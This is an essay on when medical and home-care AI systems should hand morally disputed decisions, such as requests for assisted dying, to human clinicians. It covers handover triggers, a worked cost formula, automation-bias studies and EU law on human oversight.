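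A named person can also be a scapegoat. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls this the "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the impact of a crash. A nurse who has ten seconds to approve each of a machine's decisions will take the blame for a bad one although she had no real control over it. Fabio Fossa's comment in the paper by Poulsen and colleagues helps to explain why her signature isn't enough. He argues that when an autonomous machine takes over a task that requires moral judgement when a person does it, the machine takes over the moral role as well. Corti's operator keeps that role because she still judges for herself. The nurse would need enough time and information to do the same, and the power to reject the machine's decisions.

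The other reply is that human decisions are often arbitrary, so patients lose little when a machine takes over. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, interviewed 20 members of the American public about which of two patients should get a kidney. While explaining their views, four participants changed their minds about which facts should count. Six were unsure of their judgements. One participant liked the idea of letting a computer do "the cold math", because they could then follow the result without guilt.

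This participant wants to be rid of what Sparrow thinks nobody can hand over. The wish is understandable, and a fair, published formula for allocating kidneys may well be better than a tired surgeon's hunch. But a machine's answer to a disputed question is also arbitrary, because it depends on whoever set it, and it then affects every patient. In the interviews, people who changed their minds did so because explaining themselves had brought up reasons they had missed. Human inconsistency seems a better argument for second opinions and written reasons than for removing the person.

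### Five signs that a person should decide

People would soon stop using a robot that called a nurse about every glass of water, so designers have to choose which cases need a person.

The easiest sign to program is a dispute that a professional code or a law already records. For example, the American Medical Association notes that doctors on both sides of assisted suicide act in good faith. Some laws also include a clause that lets doctors refuse to take part in something, which shows that legislators recognised that good doctors object. A company can turn these records into a list that anyone can check. But codes change slowly, and a list drawn up in 1961 would probably have left out the hiding of cancer diagnoses. A question may therefore be disputed even if it is not on the list.

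A person should check any irreversible action beforehand, because a mistake can't be corrected later. A mistaken reminder only annoys the patient until someone changes the schedule, but nothing can reverse a sterilisation or a death. Telling a relative a patient's secret can't be undone either, though it is less grave. Waiting can also be irreversible, as when a serious infection goes untreated overnight. A machine should therefore compare acting with waiting, and call a person if either would rule out the other.

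Doubt about whether a patient has capacity or is choosing freely is another reason to call a person. Doctors often disagree about capacity in borderline cases, and the right response to a refusal depends on it. In van Rysewyk and Pontier's collection, Johan Hoorn asks whether a care robot should obey every command from a patient with advanced dementia. If it did, it might unlock the front door for him at three on a winter morning, but if it never obeyed him, he would be confined to his home. If his capacity is in doubt, the robot should ask a person to assess it. The law presumes capacity, so until then the robot should not treat him as if he lacked it.

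A patient's objection should bring in a person even when nearly every doctor would approve of what the machine is doing. It is her body, and she may know something that nobody told the machine, such as that the same tablet made her faint last week. But this rule needs limits. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins imagine an elderly person who asks a robot for a fourth glass of wine, and point out that it is hard to say what a good robot would do. If the robot called a nurse every evening, it would be informing on the person it cares for. A patient may also object to the handover itself. Doctors deal with this by explaining the limits of confidentiality at the start, and a care service could do the same on the day it delivers the robot.

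The remaining sign is that a case lacks a feature shared by all the cases on which experts agreed. The Andersons' rule for refusals, for example, doesn't fit a woman who asks for a lethal drug. A designer could list what the agreed cases had in common, such as a conscious adult, a recommended treatment and a refusal, and have the machine stop when any of these is missing. Somebody has to choose what goes on the list, though. Including the patient's exact age and postcode would make every patient a new case, but if the list is too short, the machine may miss an important difference.

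Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, reaches a similar list by asking when someone should stop deferring to an AI system that is usually more reliable than they are. Lange gives four occasions:

- The question lies outside the field in which the system has proved itself.
- There is evidence of bias or recurring errors.
- A comparably reliable person or system disagrees.
- The user has reasons that the system probably didn't consider.

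Lange has in mind factual questions, such as diagnoses, on which a system can build a record of being right. No machine can build such a record on euthanasia, because nobody can check its answers. On Lange's account, there would be little reason to defer to a machine on that question in the first place.

### A rule for weighing dispute, harm and delay

A designer still has to decide how strong a sign must be. The rule below is an illustration, with invented numbers. A reference panel of doctors, nurses, ethicists and patients has judged similar cases beforehand, and the machine hands over if:

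share of the panel rejecting the action × harm if they are right > cost of delay

Harm and delay use the same units, with 1 standing for the annoyance of an unnecessary reminder.

| | Medicine reminder | Irreversible act, such as giving a lethal drug |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the panel rejecting it | 0.05 | 0.4 |
| Harm if they are right | 1 | 100 |
| Share × harm | 0.05 | 40 |
| Cost of delay | 0.5 | 2 |
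| Result | The machine goes ahead | A person takes over |

Large errors in the numbers would not change the result for the lethal drug. With 40 per cent of the panel against it, the machine could go ahead only if the harm were below 5 instead of 100. If the harm stayed at 100, the machine would hand over to a person even if only 3 per cent objected.

In cases in between, a small change in the numbers is much more likely to change the decision. Suppose a robot could tell a daughter that her mother has been skipping her tablets. About 30 per cent of the panel would object to the breach of confidence, and a day's delay counts as a harm of 1. If the breach counts as a harm of 4, multiplying it by 30 per cent gives 1.2, which is more than 1, so the robot asks a nurse. If the breach counts as 3, the result is 0.9 and the robot phones the daughter. Nobody can show that 3 is right and 4 is wrong,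 and somebody who cares a great deal about privacy might say 10.

The rule also treats the share of people who object as the chance that they are right. It still protects small minorities more than a simple vote would. In 1961 perhaps 10 per cent of doctors would have objected to hiding a cancer diagnosis. If the harm of wrongly hiding it was 20 and the harm of a day's delay was 0.5, the machine would have handed the decision to a person, because 0.1 × 20 = 2 is more than 0.5. A machine that needed only 80 per cent agreement would have hidden the diagnosis. But the person who took over would probably have been a doctor who also preferred to hide it.

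Urgency causes a different problem. Suppose the robot finds the woman with heart failure not breathing and has only an unclear note about resuscitation. If 40 per cent of the panel would reject resuscitating her, and doing it against her wishes would be a harm of 50, the product is 20. Waiting ten minutes for a doctor would be a harm of 100, because she would die. Since 20 is less than 100, the robot acts alone on a deeply disputed question. Acting alone seems right, but the rule doesn't determine which action the robot should take. A robot programmed not to resuscitate her would pass the same test, since 60 per cent of the panel would object to a harm of 100, and the product, 60, is also less than 100. Somebody has to choose the default for emergencies separately and take responsibility for it.

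The rule also doesn't account for the attention that every handover takes from somebody. Sánchez cites a test of a sepsis warning system used in hundreds of American hospitals. About 88 per cent of its alerts were false, and it still missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases. A nurse who gets seven false alarms for each real one may soon stop reading the alerts carefully.

### What to pass on, and to whom

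The message about the woman who asks for help to die should start with the facts: her exact words, when she said them, whether she has taken today's tablets, how breathless she has been this week and who was with her. Her exact words are needed because a label such as "refused medication" would hide the request. It should then list what nobody knows yet, such as whether she wants euthanasia or only to stop her tablets, and whether she is depressed. A few lines on the local law and doctors' main views would be enough to show the reader that colleagues might respond differently. The message should end with what the robot will do until someone replies.

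The machine should probably withhold any recommendation until the doctor has formed a view. Sánchez suggests that clinicians reach their own view first and treat a system's output as one more piece of evidence. The machine should also record how it classified the case. Mark Waser, in van Rysewyk and Pontier's collection, thinks that documenting how machines reach medical decisions will prove more important than the individual decisions.

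The message should normally go first to a clinician who knows the patient, because the missing facts are mostly clinical and a familiar nurse may find out in five minutes what the woman meant. But if the only doctor on the list believes that doctors must never kill, or that every competent request should be granted, the choice of doctor nearly settles the dispute. The service should therefore have a second doctor available.

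An ethics committee is more useful when doctors or relatives still disagree after they have the facts. Its members can hear everyone and test the arguments, but they don't usually make the decision. *The Notion of Neutrality in Clinical Ethics Consultation* stresses that making a recommendation is different from giving an order or deciding for others. Schmitz, Groß and Pauli (2021), in *Is there a need for a clear advice?*, studied more than ten years of consultations at a German university hospital whose ethics service doesn't have to make a recommendation. A machine that referred a case there and waited for a verdict might never get one, so a named clinician should stay responsible throughout.

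*Ethicists Can Counter Clinicians’ Perceptions of Consults as Unhelpful* (Kusterbeck, 2025) describes interviews with 113 clinicians at three academic medical centres, some of whom avoided ethics committees because they thought them unhelpful. Hospitals also differ over when a consultation is compulsory. Of 36 leading American teaching hospitals, only half had any policy requiring one in particular situations. A designer therefore can't simply copy hospitals' existing triggers for consultation. Someone who lives alone with a robot may also have no committee to turn to.

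Courts are the right place for a dispute that needs legal authority, for example when a family and doctors disagree about withdrawing treatment from someone who lacks capacity. Judges can sit at short notice, as they did over the blood transfusion in Re T, but only a person or an organisation can bring a case. The robot would only give the clinician an accurate record.

### What the machine does while it waits

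The robot needs instructions for the hours before anyone replies, because doing nothing is also a choice. The safest general policy is to prefer steps that leave every serious option open. The robot could ask the woman whether she is in pain and whether she is thinking of harming herself today. It should tell her that it has passed on what she said, and to whom. It can keep offering water and meals, and it can offer the next tablet once, without pressing her, since she may change her mind. If it controls a dispenser, it should release the usual dose and not the month's supply, because an overdose could kill her before any doctor had spoken to her.

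Under the policy, the robot also shouldn't try to argue her out of her wish or send her the address of a right-to-die society at midnight, even if these steps seem helpful. Either might be appropriate later, but a person should decide that with her.

How long a step leaves other choices open depends on the patient. She can probably miss one diuretic tablet without much harm, but after several days fluid may fill her lungs, and respecting her refusal will then be a decision about whether she lives. The service should set a deadline for each kind of message. If the nurse hasn't answered in an hour, the robot calls the doctor on duty, and if the patient says she is about to take an overdose, it calls an ambulance at once.

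Sometimes every option is irreversible. Suppose an unconscious Jehovah's Witness is bleeding heavily and carries an unsigned card refusing blood. A transfusion would save her life, but she may believe that it is a grave sin, and it can't be undone. The law and the hospital need to have a default for such cases before they arise, and a machine should only follow that default.

Ben Byford, another contributor to the paper by Poulsen and colleagues, points out that in many fields people are too slow to take over. A passenger reading a book in a driverless car may not look up in time, and he thinks it may be safer never to hand control to the passenger. Most disputed questions in medicine allow more time. A decision on a request to die can nearly always wait until morning, though a patient in severe distress may not feel that it can.

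### Whether the person really decides

Handing a decision to a person is pointless if the person simply agrees with the machine. Sánchez describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists graded mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
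|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced readers were right less than half the time after a wrong suggestion. However, the researchers had invented the suggestions and made them wrong far more often than those of a system in clinical use would be. The readers also knew that their mistakes would not harm any patients. The experiment shows that experts can be misled, but not how often this happens in a clinic.

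A machine can also mislead people by reporting nothing. In another study in the review, an AI system missed certain cancers. Ten British breast-screening readers found 71 per cent of those cancers unaided, but only 39 per cent when they used the system. A nurse who is used to a robot reporting problems may assume that a patient is fine whenever it reports none. A missed trigger could then be worse than having no robot, because without one the nurse might have asked the patient herself.

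Training doctors to use AI doesn't seem to stop its wrong suggestions from misleading them. Sánchez reports a trial in which 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on AI worked through six cases with a language model. Those who received deliberately wrong suggestions in three of the cases reasoned less accurately than the others. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may have helped somewhat.

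*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) tested an assistant that listened while 13 Spanish family doctors talked to simulated patients. Doctors included the correct diagnosis in their top three in 74.6 per cent of consultations with its help and 62.3 per cent without it. When the assistant was wrong, doctors who could see its suggestion gave the same wrong diagnosis 55.8 per cent of the time, compared with 38.8 per cent for doctors who couldn't see it. This difference of 17 percentage points could be due to chance. The research team included someone from the company that makes the assistant, so an independent repeat would be valuable.

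Doctors can also rely on AI too little. In a trial that Sánchez reviews, GPT-4 alone scored 92 per cent on difficult diagnoses, but doctors with access to it scored 76 per cent and doctors without it scored 74 per cent. In another experiment in the review, bad advice from a human expert did about as much damage as the same advice from an AI system. A doctor briefed by a senior colleague might therefore be no more independent than one briefed by a machine.

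All these studies tested diagnoses, for which the researchers knew the right answer. Over-reliance would be harder to detect on a moral question, because a doctor who had adopted the machine's view of euthanasia would sound the same as one who had reached it alone. Dreher, Sauer and colleagues (2026) interviewed 17 trainee GPs in Germany for *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, and 14 insisted that the decision stays with the doctor. Seven saw a danger that doctors would adopt a model's answers uncritically, and three admitted that a model had strongly influenced them or nearly done so. One trainee said that GPs are often "lone wolves" with no colleague to ask, which makes it more tempting to accept an answer. The doctor who takes a call from a home-care robot is also likely to have no colleague to ask.

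A hospital could ask the doctor to write down a view before seeing the machine's recommendation, and to give a reason for the final decision other than that recommendation. Sánchez cites similar advice from Daniel Sokol, who also reports that England's health service has received the first negligence claims to list AI as a possible factor. Written reasons would help the woman's daughter more than a signature. They would also let the hospital notice if a doctor had agreed with the machine 200 times in a row.

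Even fully independent experts may give the same patient different answers. In the early 1990s, people attending a meeting of the Society for Bioethics Consultation in the United States, most of whom sat on ethics committees, considered seven versions of a case about a patient in a persistent vegetative state. They broadly agreed about only one version, in which the patient, through an advance directive, and the family had both asked for treatment to stop. In that version, 93 per cent recommended stopping all treatment. None of them followed the directive in every version. Their advice also varied with whether they would want to be kept alive in that state themselves.

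*Clinical Ethics Consultation* describes a much smaller comparison in which two American and two Japanese experts analysed the same case of a patient with Alzheimer's disease. Experts in both countries tried to build consensus, but they differed in what they recommended and how they assessed the treatments and the person speaking for the patient. Four people are too few to show how the two countries differ, though the result fits the earlier survey. Agreement within a single committee isn't necessarily reassuring either. *Evaluating the effectiveness of clinical ethics committees* mentions the concern that members may agree only because they are too much alike.

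This variation is a serious problem if a handover is meant to find the right answer. It is less of a problem if the aim is accountability, which requires only that somebody can explain the answer and be made to reconsider it. The people Keswani and colleagues interviewed seem to have wanted something similar. Thirteen of the 20 thought AI could be useful in allocating kidneys, but 17 urged caution and a good deal of human oversight, and six said a person should make the final decision. One was frightened by the idea of a system that no longer felt that a "person's life has value". However, they were lay people talking about hypothetical patients, and patients who had waited years for a kidney might care more about speed.

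### What European law requires

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision made by a machine alone if it has legal or similarly significant effects. The right does not cover decisions that are necessary for a contract, that a law authorises or to which the person has explicitly consented. A decision that relies on health data needs either explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest. Where the exception is consent or a contract, the person can still demand human intervention, put her own case and contest the decision.

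A ruling that a patient qualifies for assisted dying would certainly count as a significant decision under Article 22 of the GDPR, unlike a reminder to take medicine. The rule might still apply to a hospital where a doctor signs the ruling only as a formality. In 2023 the EU's highest court held that an automated credit score can itself be a decision under Article 22 if lenders draw strongly on it, and the same reasoning could apply to a software recommendation that a doctor always signs. Article 22 remains in force in late 2026, although the European Commission proposed rewording it in November 2025. Britain has loosened its own version but kept stricter limits for decisions based on health data.

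Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively, which includes understanding their limits, ignoring or reversing their output, and stopping them. Overseers must also be able to remain aware of the tendency to over-rely on machines, though the trial of trained doctors suggests that awareness may not be enough. The article doesn't require a person to approve each decision. It covers AI in medical devices that need an outside safety assessment, so a robot that only reminds people to drink water may not be covered. As of late 2026, the article does not yet apply to those devices. It was due to apply to them from August 2027, but the EU has moved to postpone that to August 2028.
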